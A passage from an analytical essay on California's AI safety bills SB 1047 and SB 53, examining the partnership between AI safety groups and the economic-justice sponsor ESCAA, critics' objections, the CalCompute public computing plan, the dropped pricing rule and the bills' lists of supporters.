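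He did not want safety advocates to become socialists, and compared the possible alliance to the Western powers' alliance with "unsavory socialists" to defeat Nazi Germany. He advised them to see what Ball's side and the socialists would each offer and take the better deal. He doubted that a weaker bill would win over the companies, since the sponsors had already made large concessions on SB 1047 and the companies had opposed it anyway.

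The popular front did not form around Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Wiblin had imagined something broader than SB 1047, but Wiener told Lawfare that he started SB 53 from the least controversial parts of that vetoed bill. ESCAA still remained a sponsor, so the alliance did not depend on continually adding restrictions to satisfy the left.

### Coverage in the left-wing press

Two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs, did much to change Alexander's mind. He quoted a Jacobin passage that described the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity," with trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society groups on the other. He presented it as coverage of the fight over SB 1047, but it comes from a cover story published in January 2024, the month before Wiener introduced the bill.

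Lovely wrote that story, as well as Jacobin's article on the veto. He is an effective altruist, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money and effort into preventing AI catastrophe. Alexander disclosed this in a footnote. He argued, fairly, that Jacobin's willingness to publish Lovely still pointed to a wider change among socialists. But an article by someone who already belonged to both groups is limited evidence that socialists were becoming more sympathetic to effective altruists.

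The same caution applies to The Nation, an older left-wing magazine, which published Lovely's *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) two weeks before the Assembly vote. The article presents the fight as between "AI's capitalists" and a coalition of civil society groups, workers and the public. Olle told Lovely that the bill was about "who decides" the safety standards for a powerful technology, and that the people now deciding could "fit in a minivan." The article does not mention CalCompute and argues for the bill to left-wing readers entirely on grounds of safety and corporate power.

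Current Affairs provides better evidence of a change of mind. Its editor, Nathan Robinson, wrote that he had once dismissed most claims about AI as hype, partly because they came from people who had exaggerated about cryptocurrency, but that using the technology had changed his view. He now worried about autonomous weapons and engineered viruses, and objected that institutions beyond the public's control were creating these risks. His article, *Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer*, supported the kind of law the safety groups wanted, for reasons close to Olle's.

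### A bargain or a shared diagnosis

Alexander's story of two wish lists describes a bargain, in which each side supports something it cares little about in return for help with something it wants. Lovely's articles suggest instead that both sides share the belief that AI companies have strong incentives to take risks at the public's expense and that only the law can restrain them. Partners in a bargain would be expected to promote their own halves of the bill, while partners who shared that belief would be more likely to make each other's arguments.

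The groups emphasized different parts of the bills in their publicity, which looks like the result of a bargain, but organizations with different members usually do this even when they agree on all of a bill. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, ESCAA's headline was about the "public cloud" and its release covered the safety rules second, while Wiener's office put the safety standards first. After the bill was vetoed, Natalie Foster used her CalMatters essay to urge lawmakers not to let CalCompute "die on the vine" with it. In July 2025 Encode announced the expanded version of SB 53 with a long description of its transparency rules and mentioned CalCompute only in a quotation from Olle.

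The sponsors' statements about the companies fit a shared diagnosis better than a trade. Calvin described AI safety as a collective action problem. Companies have to choose between investing in safety and making money quickly, he said, and "left to their own devices, companies are going to choose the latter." He included Anthropic, which he admired, among the large companies with this problem. Senator Scott Wiener compared AI to social media in September 2023, months before Olle did so in defense of SB 1047. After the veto, his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the decision a setback for "oversight of massive corporations." Olle told Lovely that she was focused on catastrophic risk, and she did not treat the safety rules as something to accept in exchange for a computing cluster.

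The safety groups' early sponsorship of SB 53 is harder to interpret. In April 2025, when the bill contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections, the California Senate Judiciary Committee already listed Encode and Secure AI Project as sponsors with ESCAA. This might suggest real support for public computing, but the groups also had reason to expect the safety rules they wanted, because Wiener had said he would consider adding more to the bill once Newsom's working group reported. Encode's later conduct is slightly stronger evidence of real support. California Compute, a coalition campaigning to get CalCompute built, lists Encode as a partner along with the Economic Security Project, although SB 53 had by then given Encode its transparency law.

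Both descriptions are partly right. The sponsors agreed that companies would not restrain themselves, which made it easy to support each other's proposals. They agreed less about the cause. Calvin worried that competition pushes companies to release products before they are safe, while ESCAA worried that a lack of competition leaves a few companies free to do as they like. Safety rules could help with either problem. A public cluster that brought in more developers would address ESCAA's concern but might add to Calvin's.

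## The case against joining the two causes

Few critics of SB 1047 singled out ESCAA. Dean Ball feared that safety advocates would ally with the left in general. Investors and academics thought the bill would entrench the largest companies, and several members of Congress wanted lawmakers to address the harm AI was already doing. All of these objections are relevant to the partnership, though some don't apply to it well.

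### Turning safety into an anti-AI cause

Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, published his warning the day after the veto in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He welcomed the veto. The bill combined liability for developers, audits, whistleblower protection, customer checks at data centers and a state-owned computing cluster, which he thought was too much at once. In his view, the public had seriously debated only the liability.

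Ball worried more about what the bill's supporters would do after losing. Some were talking about teaming up with unions and anti-disinformation campaigners, and he thought this had already begun. Late in the campaign, Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. He wrote that some of them dismissed the possibility of catastrophe but backed the bill because they disliked AI.

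Ball expected such an alliance to produce bad policy. The new allies would want rules for particular uses of AI, and he thought those rules would spread without limit because officials can describe almost any valuable activity as "high stakes." He pointed out that the official definition of "critical infrastructure" already includes casinos and ballparks. He also thought the safety movement would lose what was good about it. Although he often disagreed with safety advocates, he considered them "pro-science, techno-optimist, anti-stagnation" and wary of heavy state intervention, and he credited them with seeing the technology coming before he did. He thought joining the left would make them "just another generic left-wing cause," though he admitted it might work politically. He preferred that they take up audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately and look for a compromise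 on each.

Other people noticed the same thing about the actors. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed for Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, said SB 1047 had "essentially nothing to do with things they care about." An opponent of the bill, writing in the newsletter From the New World, thought the movement's original reasoning gave way during the campaign to familiar arguments about social media and partisan politics. Scott Alexander was more generous on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought the union's letter to Newsom read like support for any bill against AI, but that a later open letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk, and that a few people in show business had cared about the subject for years.

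ESCAA talks about entrepreneurs and wider access to AI, so it is a poor example of what Ball feared. Someone who wants a smaller government may object to a state-owned computing cluster, but it is hard to call such a project anti-technology.

Alexander replied to Ball that compromise had already failed. According to Kohler, Wiener's concessions on SB 1047 included removing the criminal penalties for perjury, narrowing the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and asking developers for "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Alexander wanted Ball to show that some hidden group of opponents would have switched sides if the sponsors had weakened the bill slightly more.

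The record on SB 1047 mostly supports Alexander, with Anthropic's late support the main exception, but the record on SB 53 is better for Ball. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor," and by September 2025 Wiener had also dropped its audits, cut its penalties and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had all opposed SB 1047, took the softer position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53 and thanked Wiener for the improvements. Anthropic supported the bill outright. A weaker bill could therefore reduce some opposition, although the three business groups had still not endorsed SB 53 days before the final vote.

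SB 53 also came close to what Ball had recommended. On a Lawfare podcast about SB 1047, he had called transparency about safety plans "just a good idea in general for the industry." The safety groups ended up with a bill built around transparency. ESCAA co-sponsored it with them, and the state labor federation and SEIU California supported it. In this case, an alliance with progressives did not lead to the sprawling regulation Ball had predicted.

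His warning may have more force outside Sacramento. Understanding AI's 2026 article *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an NBC survey in which 46 percent of Americans had a negative impression of AI and 26 percent a positive one, and suggests that an anti-AI movement could become a "political juggernaut" with allies in both parties. Some people who share the safety movement's concerns think it has been too slow to reach out. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack linked to fears about AI, argues that a small technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anger into politics. If public hostility to AI was going to grow anyway, safety advocates could not have prevented it by avoiding unions, and could only choose whether to have any influence over it.

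### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

The more awkward objection for an antimonopoly group is that safety rules may help the companies it wants to restrain. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for small and large companies. Lemley thought "the Googles of the world" could easily set up compliance and monitoring systems, while start-ups would struggle. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to pay for compliance long before they knew whether a product was viable, which would give the largest companies an unfair advantage.

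Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the Google Brain research group, wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that companies that didn't want to compete with open-source software were exaggerating the risks of AI. After the veto, he argued in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) that a focus on speculative dangers left room for lobbying "that can enrich a small number of people."

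The usual reply, which Calvin gave, was that the bill covered only companies rich enough to pay for testing. The Markup (2024) and Lovely also pointed to the bill's limits. This reply convincingly answers the claim about compliance costs. Some of Chamber of Progress's case also concerned an early draft, including the threat of prosecution for perjury, which Wiener later removed.

The thresholds are a weaker answer to the argument about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat, told Wiener in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that small companies have advanced models to work with because bigger companies have made them available. If the original developer could be liable for what others did with its model, it would stop releasing its models openly, and start-ups would have to rent access. A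 coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) called the likely result a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI." The legal duty would fall on a company like Meta, but start-ups would suffer even though the bill never mentioned them.

Critics had focused on the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which start-ups quoted by ITPro said could become a "de facto ban on open-source AI development." Wiener (2024) answered part of this objection in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, pointing out that the requirement covered only models still in the developer's possession. It therefore no longer applied once a company had released a model openly. But the developer still had to take reasonable care that its model would not enable a catastrophe, and nobody could be sure how a court would apply that standard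 to a model that other people had altered. Some developers might well have decided not to release their models openly because of that risk.

Fei-Fei Li's version of the argument was relevant to ESCAA's own plan. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm the AI ecosystem*, Li (2024) wrote that academic models fell below the bill's threshold only because universities had so little money for computing. If the government corrected that imbalance, as Li wanted, "academia would fall under SB-1047's regulation." Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models, made a similar point in Goldman (2024), *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, saying that some of the models the bill covered might come from public bodies, charities or coalitions of researchers.

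If CalCompute had grown large enough, its users could have become subject to the safety rules in the same bill. This was very unlikely on a budget similar to that of New York's Empire AI. It is also not obvious that universities should be exempt, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous in a public laboratory as in a private one. Yoshua Bengio, who replied to Li nine days later in Fortune (2024), thought the bill would help research by giving developers a reason to invest in AI safety.

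Several of the critics had money at stake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said in its letter against the bill that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. The firm presented itself as the champion of "little tech," but Lovely noted that it had also invested in OpenAI and Facebook. Fortune published Li's article without mentioning that the firm had backed her AI start-up. Ng runs AI Fund, which invests in AI companies. Lovely also reported that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team.

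The bill's supporters had interests of their own. Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, advised Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which supported SB 1047. Alexander wrote that Hendrycks had given up a stake in an AI safety company after opponents of the bill called it a conflict of interest, and had turned down $20 million in xAI shares. These interests don't establish whether the bill would have hurt competition. Although investors in start-ups have good reason to exaggerate threats to those companies, they are also likely to notice real ones.

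Alexander thought the opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI did settle the matter, and proved the critics "exactly wrong."

The three companies' opposition counts heavily against the claim that large companies were behind the bill. It is weaker evidence of how the bill would have affected competition, because a company may fight a rule that costs it money even if the rule costs its rivals more. The three companies also had other reasons to object. OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle national security risks. Meta releases its models openly, so it would have been the first to feel the burden that Lofgren described. The industry was also divided, with xAI and, more cautiously, Anthropic supporting the bill.

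Supporters of SB 1047 kept promising that only a few major firms would have to comply. In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat, warned that if the bill passed, those firms could "influence regulatory processes to protect their power" (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). Companies that fought the bill in the legislature might still shape how the state applied it, because it left the state to update its thresholds and referred developers to industry best practices.

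Alexander also looked at stock prices. On the first trading day after the veto, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index, although prediction markets had put the bill's chance of becoming law at one in three. If SB 1047 would have wrecked the industry, he argued, these shares should have jumped. By the same reasoning, they should have fallen if the bill would have protected Alphabet and Microsoft from competition. But one day's prices for four enormous companies could easily hide an effect in either direction, and the loss of a few start-ups would hardly affect them.

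The argument about incumbents is much weaker against SB 53, because a law that puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues is unlikely to protect the biggest ones. In a joint letter, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that the bill was too lenient on small developers. They gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model despite its size, and wanted the law to focus on "model risk, not developer size." This was a fair point about safety, and Newsom's working group had made it too.

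A milder objection is that ESCAA backed a bill that did little to weaken monopolies, even though it didn't strengthen them. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that the company and many other leading developers already followed. Such a law requires little change from the leading companies, which may be why some of them accepted it.

### Present harms and public computing

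In her August 7, 2024, letter to Wiener, Lofgren also made the most common complaint among progressive critics of the AI industry. She wrote that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. Roll Call (2024) reported that eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren and Eshoo, made a similar criticism in an August 15 letter to Newsom.

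Ro Khanna was another of the eight. In a statement reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, he said he had been pushing for AI regulation that would protect workers and address "an increase in wealth disparity." Those goals are closer to ESCAA's traditional concerns than anything in the bill. Khanna still thought SB 1047 would be ineffective and would punish small businesses.

The more serious form of this complaint is that a legislature that spends a year arguing about engineered viruses has less attention for people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accused the industry of diverting attention in this way before SB 1047 existed, describing talk of existential risk as a play to "take all the air out of the room." Lofgren and Eshoo also argued, on practical grounds, that the government should prevent biological and chemical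 weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to build them, since a state law could not keep a model from circulating on the internet.

Wiener replied to Lofgren on August 11. He rejected the word "hypothetical," pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models. He also explained that Congress often gathers everything on a subject into one large package, while California's legislators take up bills one at a time and rarely expect any of them to solve a whole problem. The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, about 30 were still moving, and some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those as well.

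Wiener listed nine of the other bills. Eight dealt with deepfakes and other AI-generated material, in pornography, election advertising and elsewhere. The ninth would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess their impact, which bears on discrimination. None of the nine addressed environmental damage or job losses, so he had answered only part of Lofgren's list. Of the subjects on that list, job losses might have mattered most to an economic-justice group.

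Still, there is little sign that SB 1047 crowded out the other bills. Newsom said he signed 17 other AI bills from the same session, a count that Ball cited. Some of them might have been stronger if SB 1047 had not taken up so much of the debate, but none of these critics named an example.

The committee staff who analyzed SB 53 a year later saw no conflict between the two sets of concerns. They described deepfakes, bias and job losses as harms that had already occurred, and widespread harm from misuse or loss of control as a subject of continuing research. They also wrote that a market dominated by a few companies makes many of these risks worse. If hospitals and banks all rely on the same few models, for instance, one flaw could affect all of them. This explanation for joining the two causes is missing from ESCAA's own statements, although SB 53 does not directly address market concentration.

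On a more cynical reading of the partnership, CalCompute may have been a cheap way to make a safety bill look egalitarian, helped by ESCAA's name, because it would cost the state nothing until the legislature funded it. Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna and Li did not make this accusation. The timing counts against it, at least as far as ESCAA is concerned, because Wiener's outline already included CalCompute before he recruited any sponsors.

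If CalCompute was meant as cover, it also worked badly. Lofgren and Eshoo opposed SB 1047 even though they wrote that they would support its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, "although funding sources for the measure remain unclear." Li called for "doubling down on public-sector AI investment" in the same article that attacked the bill. An article in Tech Policy Press later used the bill as an example of what "safetyists" want, citing its safety plans, audits and liability.

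These critics point to a drawback of the pairing that mainly affected ESCAA. Lofgren and Eshoo liked the public cluster but objected to the safety rules, so they might have supported a separate bill on public computing. Because one bill contained both, they urged the legislature to reject it, and Newsom's veto ended both proposals.

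## What the economic-justice sponsor got into the bills

An organization can co-sponsor a bill without changing its text, and Wiener's September 2023 outline already contained CalCompute, so the plan's presence in SB 1047 does not prove that ESCAA had any effect. Better evidence would be an economic provision that appeared after ESCAA joined, or changes that brought CalCompute closer to what ESCAA wanted. California publishes a new version of a bill each time a house amends it, so it is possible to look for both.

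SB 1047 gained a second economic provision after the outline, a rule on the prices that AI developers and cloud companies charge. That rule lasted until August 2024. CalCompute stayed in both bills, although the state's task changed from creating a cluster to planning one.

| Text | Safety duties | Economic provisions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced, February 7, 2024 | Developers must rule out dangerous capabilities or adopt a safety protocol and a means of shutdown; a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, oversees them | Uniform public prices for large models and cloud computing; consultants to create CalCompute, if funded |
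| SB 1047, July 3, 2024 | Safety protocol for every model the bill covers; outside audits from 2028; yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Pricing rule stays, with an exception for public, academic and noncommercial research users; CalCompute almost unchanged |
| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | "Reasonable care" standard; audits from 2026; no Frontier Model Division or perjury penalty; largest fines only after harm or an imminent threat | No pricing rule; a consortium to plan CalCompute, if funded |
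| SB 53, March 2025 | Whistleblower protections only | A consortium to plan CalCompute, if funded |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Adds safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting; maximum penalty of $10 million | CalCompute stays |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Same main duties; maximum penalty of $1 million; whistleblower protections for fewer people | CalCompute stays, with three of 14 seats for labor |

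### The pricing rule

The first version of SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), included a rule on pricing and access. Section 22605 would have required developers that sold access to a "covered model," meaning one powerful enough to fall under the bill, to publish a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule." Companies that operated large computing clusters would have had to do the same for access to their clusters. Prices could vary with the quality and quantity of the service, but both groups had to avoid "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in deciding what to charge and whom to serve.

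The rule applied to any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform the 10^26 operations that brought a model under the bill. The rule therefore covered the big cloud companies but not small hosting firms.

The rule prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful, and the bill did not define "noncompetitive activity," so the main new requirement was the public price list. A cloud company that builds models, or has invested in a company that does, may want to give that business better terms than its competitors get. A public price list would have made this harder to hide. The rule resembled one of Narechania and Sitaraman's antimonopoly tools. In its February 2024 release, Economic Security California Action described the safety tests and then gave the rule a single sentence, promising "fair and transparent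 pricing."

Enforcement would have been awkward. Only the Attorney General could sue, and the maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of developing the covered model. It is hard to see how a court would have applied that formula to a cloud company with no model of its own that had charged two customers different prices.

The July 3 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) included an exception to the pricing rule that let cloud operators offer free, discounted or preferential access to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial research. It also listed a breach of the rule among the bill's "unlawful acts." So the bill's drafters were still adjusting the rule six weeks before it was removed.

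On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with many amendments, including one that removed the rule. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published on a website that supported the bill, attributed the change to "feedback from startups and larger companies about unintended consequences." Opposition from large companies was predictable, but start-ups were among the customers the rule was meant to help. They may have been concerned because cloud companies often attract start-ups with free credits. The July exception did not cover commercial users, so a uniform price list might have ended those offers.

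Some of the bill's safety-minded supporters were glad that the pricing rule was removed. In *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the bill the best light-touch law its supporters could hope for, but thought the pricing section was "out of place" and might interfere with the market. He was not speaking for the sponsors, but his comment suggests that the idea had not come from safety advocates.

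The safety sponsors lost more than ESCAA did in the same round of amendments. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with many of the changes and described several as compromises that weakened the bill. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division entirely, as they did the pricing rule. The state could also no longer impose its largest fines until a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat, which Mowshowitz found "rather scary" in a bill about catastrophes. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Wiener gave up the economic provisions to protect the safety ones.

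The only trace of the pricing rule in the California Legislature's enrolled text, the version that went to Newsom, is a gap in the section numbers, which jump from 22604 to 22606. ESCAA remained a sponsor, and less than two weeks after the committee's vote, Olle urged Newsom to sign the bill. SB 53 did not revive the rule.

### From creating a cluster to planning one

The first version of SB 1047 required the Department of Technology to hire consultants "to create a public cloud computing cluster." The cluster's main purposes were research into the safe deployment of large AI models and "equitable innovation." The consultants had to consider seven subjects, including the cloud market, with its "dominant cloud providers," how much computing power each had and what they charged. They also had to consider how the state could use computing in a security, health or natural disaster emergency,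 a use ESCAA's release also mentioned. The department would report to the legislature every year, with no end date.

The July version was almost the same. By August 22, a 14-member consortium within GovOps had replaced the Department of Technology and its consultants. The consortium would "develop a framework" for CalCompute and deliver one report by January 1, 2026.

The change probably came in the same round of amendments that removed the pricing rule. Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024) quoted a statement that the committee's amendments narrowed "the scope of the cloud compute provisions." That phrase could refer to the pricing rule, CalCompute or both. It probably does not refer to the customer checks the bill required of data centers, because Mowshowitz found those essentially unchanged.

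Going from creating a cluster to writing a report about one was a smaller step back in practice than on paper. The original consultants were also supposed to produce a plan, and from the first version onward the whole section would have taken effect only if a state budget provided money for it.

Other changes to the plan were closer to ESCAA's idea of a public option. The consortium had to try to place CalCompute within the University of California and recommend "equitable pathways" into technology work. The consortium's members would come from groups including labor organizations and consumer advocates. If it proposed a partnership with a technology company, it had to describe the partnership and show that CalCompute would still be "fully owned and hosted." Expanding access to computing became one of the plan's two stated goals, and research into safe deployment was no longer its main focus.

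The revision did less for ESCAA's case against monopoly. The consortium would survey the state's cloud infrastructure in general, but the bill no longer required anyone to examine the dominant providers, their relative size or their prices. With the pricing rule also gone, SB 1047 included a public alternative to the big cloud companies but nothing to address their conduct in the market.

### How SB 53 grew around CalCompute

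SB 53 started with the part of SB 1047 that ESCAA cared about most. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) reproduces the bill as it stood that month, with CalCompute in the first section and whistleblower protections in the second. The CalCompute language came almost word for word from the final SB 1047. The report was now due on January 1, 2027, a year later than before, and the legislature had slightly more freedom over funding because the money could come from a budget act "or other measure."

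The whistleblower section protected people who reported that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk." Under the bill's definition, the activities had to risk killing or seriously injuring over 100 people, or causing damage above $1 billion.

For the first half of 2025, public computing was a large part of a bill that two AI safety groups were sponsoring. Its inclusion is evidence that Wiener took the plan seriously, since he could have left it out when he started again. But Wiener had said he began with the least controversial parts of SB 1047, and CalCompute might have qualified as one of them without ESCAA's help.

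Wiener brought back the safety rules in July, after Newsom's working group published its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. He added duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents. The report gave him a strong argument for these duties, because he could now offer Newsom a bill that followed the advice of the governor's own experts.

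In the findings at the start of the law, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature praised the working group's "sound principles" and mentioned the report by name. It also explained why voluntary commitments were not enough. The major developers had already adopted safety frameworks, but some were not reporting consistently or in sufficient detail.

The report does not account for CalCompute in the same way. In September, Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 enacted the working group's recommendations on safety disclosures, incident reports and whistleblowers. The office described CalCompute separately, as "an industrial policy for AI."

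The bills' findings suggest that the economic argument became less prominent between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 contained a finding that researchers and start-ups should have access to computing, as large companies do. SB 53 became law with ESCAA's program but without the group's explanation of why California needed it. None of the law's 16 findings mentions public computing or access to it, or describes the AI market as concentrated. The closest is a statement that transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust."

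The September amendments mainly affected the safety duties. The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest companies it is a far smaller share.

The whistleblower protections had also narrowed. The March version covered employees, contractors, corporate officers, and unpaid advisers involved in managing the risk. The new protections in the final law cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other workers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. But the definition of catastrophic risk became broader, with the threshold falling from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

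CalCompute came through the year without a comparable cut. Companies had little reason to fight it.

### What the CalCompute section requires

The plan and its GovOps consortium are now in section 11546.8 of California's Government Code. The cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and help people use it.

The section seems to call for the University of California or another public body to own the cluster. It does not name an owner, but it requires the cluster to be public and the consortium to make "reasonable efforts" to establish it within the university "to the extent possible." With a public owner, the state could not simply rent machines from Amazon or Microsoft, though it might still depend on Nvidia for chips.

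According to the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, three authorities appoint the consortium's 14 members. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight, of whom four represent the University of California, other research institutions and national laboratories, and four are experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of "impacted workforce labor organizations." The Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from other interested groups, such as ethicists, consumer advocates and public interest advocates.

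These fixed numbers were new. The final SB 1047 and the March version of SB 53 listed the kinds of people who should serve, including labor representatives, but did not set the number of each. Labor now has three guaranteed seats, and labor and public interest members together hold six, two short of a majority. Someone from ESCAA could qualify for a public interest seat, though the law does not reserve one for the group.

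The consortium's report must contain seven parts:

- a survey of California's public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of money
- recommendations on how to govern and operate it
- recommendations on its use, including how to choose users and projects
- an analysis of the state's technology workforce and fair ways to strengthen it
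- details of any proposed partnerships or contracts with companies and other nongovernmental organizations
- recommendations on giving priority to the existing public sector workforce

Two of the seven parts concern workers, who got less attention in ESCAA's public case for the bills. The section does not mention start-ups, which were central to that case. It requires "equitable innovation" and wider access to computing, but leaves the consortium to recommend who should get that access. If a university hosts the cluster, academic researchers may have an advantage.

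The members receive no pay beyond their expenses, and the consortium dissolves when GovOps submits the report. The section sets no size, budget, or construction date for the cluster. The legislature would have to make those decisions afterward, without a permanent body to press for them.

Even the planning depends on state funding, because a final clause makes the whole section operative "only upon an appropriation." Until the legislature provides money, GovOps has no duty to form the consortium or produce the report. The section also allows the University of California to accept private donations for CalCompute, but that permission depends on the appropriation too, so donations cannot replace it. The clause does not extend the report's deadline of January 1, 2027, so if the money arrived late in 2026, the consortium would have only weeks to finish the report.

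SB 53's public compute cluster depends on an appropriation, but its safety duties do not. Descriptions of the law sometimes left this out. Wiener's office said in September 2025 that SB 53 "establishes a public cloud compute cluster." A California Legislature bill analysis more accurately described the bill as providing, "upon appropriation," for a framework to create one. Even the framework depended on budget decisions in 2026.

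### How much of this was ESCAA's doing

The pricing rule, which appeared only after Wiener had recruited sponsors, is the best sign that ESCAA influenced the text. It came from the antimonopoly ideas that ESCAA's national organization was promoting, and it had little to do with catastrophic risk. ESCAA may not have written it, since Wiener's staff could have found the idea elsewhere, but no other sponsor had as clear a reason to want it.

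The evidence of ESCAA's influence on CalCompute is weaker. The plan came before ESCAA's involvement, and some of the later changes may have come from other groups, such as unions, which had an obvious interest in the labor seats. CalCompute's survival is a stronger argument for ESCAA's influence. Wiener could have dropped the unfunded program in 2025 to give the new bill an easier path, but he put it at the front of the bill instead.

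ESCAA seems to have helped shape the bills as well as sponsor them, but it had the most influence on provisions that posed little threat to companies' interests. The one provision that would have restricted how companies did business was removed within about six months, while the one that placed no requirements on them became law.

The drafts don't show how this happened. ESCAA may have fought to keep the pricing rule and lost, given it up willingly to protect CalCompute, or agreed with the start-ups that it was badly written, and the final text would be the same in each case. The drafts also can't confirm the deal that Scott Alexander reported secondhand, because a bill lists the legislator who introduced it as its author, even if someone else wrote the text. Emails between the sponsors and Wiener's staff, or their accounts of the August 2024 negotiations, would be much better evidence.

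## Whether the alliance won votes and public support

One argument for the pairing is that it made the bills easier to pass. ESCAA might bring in unions and progressive groups, and CalCompute would give legislators a reason to support a bill that regulated a major California industry. Both bills passed the legislature by wide margins. But both had the same economic-justice sponsor and a version of CalCompute, so comparing them cannot directly show what the sponsor or CalCompute contributed. The lists of supporters, the polls and Newsom's explanations offer some indirect evidence.

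### Who supported each bill

Committee staff in California list the organizations that register a position on a bill. The fairest comparison is between two lists from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, made at a similar point in each session. In *SB 1047*, from June 2024, the committee's staff listed 39 supporters of that bill, including its three sponsors. In July 2025 they listed 38 supporters of SB 53, counting Encode once although it appears under three names. By September 11, 2025, SB 53 had 54 listed supporters.

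The table sorts these organizations by their main work. Some could fit in more than one row, so small differences mean little.

| Type of organization | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| Labor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Economic justice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Technology equity, privacy and accountability | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Children, parents and young people | 0 | 3 | 10 |
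| Companies and investors | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Other | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 39 | 38 | 54 |

ESCAA is the only economic-justice group on each list, appearing in 2024 under the name of its national organization. The Latino Community Foundation, classified here as "other," could count as a second for SB 1047, but it is not on the lists for SB 53. If ESCAA's sponsorship had brought other anti-poverty groups into the campaign, they should appear on the lists too, but they do not.

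Labor support grew. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), from April, listed only one union as a supporter, an ironworkers' council, although staff wrote that "labor organizations" backed the bill. By June, the ironworkers were no longer listed and SEIU California had joined. Both unions supported SB 53, and the California Federation of Labor Unions joined them between July and September 2025.

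ESCAA may have helped recruit the unions, but they had their own reason to support the bill because it gave labor seats on the CalCompute planning body. The University of California, which also joined for SB 53, was the preferred host for the CalCompute cluster. These two cases are the best evidence in the lists that public computing attracted support, though it could have done so without ESCAA as a sponsor.

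Apart from ESCAA and Encode, only eight supporters appear on both the June 2024 and September 2025 lists. They include SEIU California, the progressive network Indivisible and the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of SB 1047, is missing from the SB 53 lists, as are most of the small technology companies that supported the earlier bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy had offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. Oakland Privacy supported SB 53, while the foundation does not appear on either list. A missing organization did not necessarily change its mind, since it may not have sent a letter.

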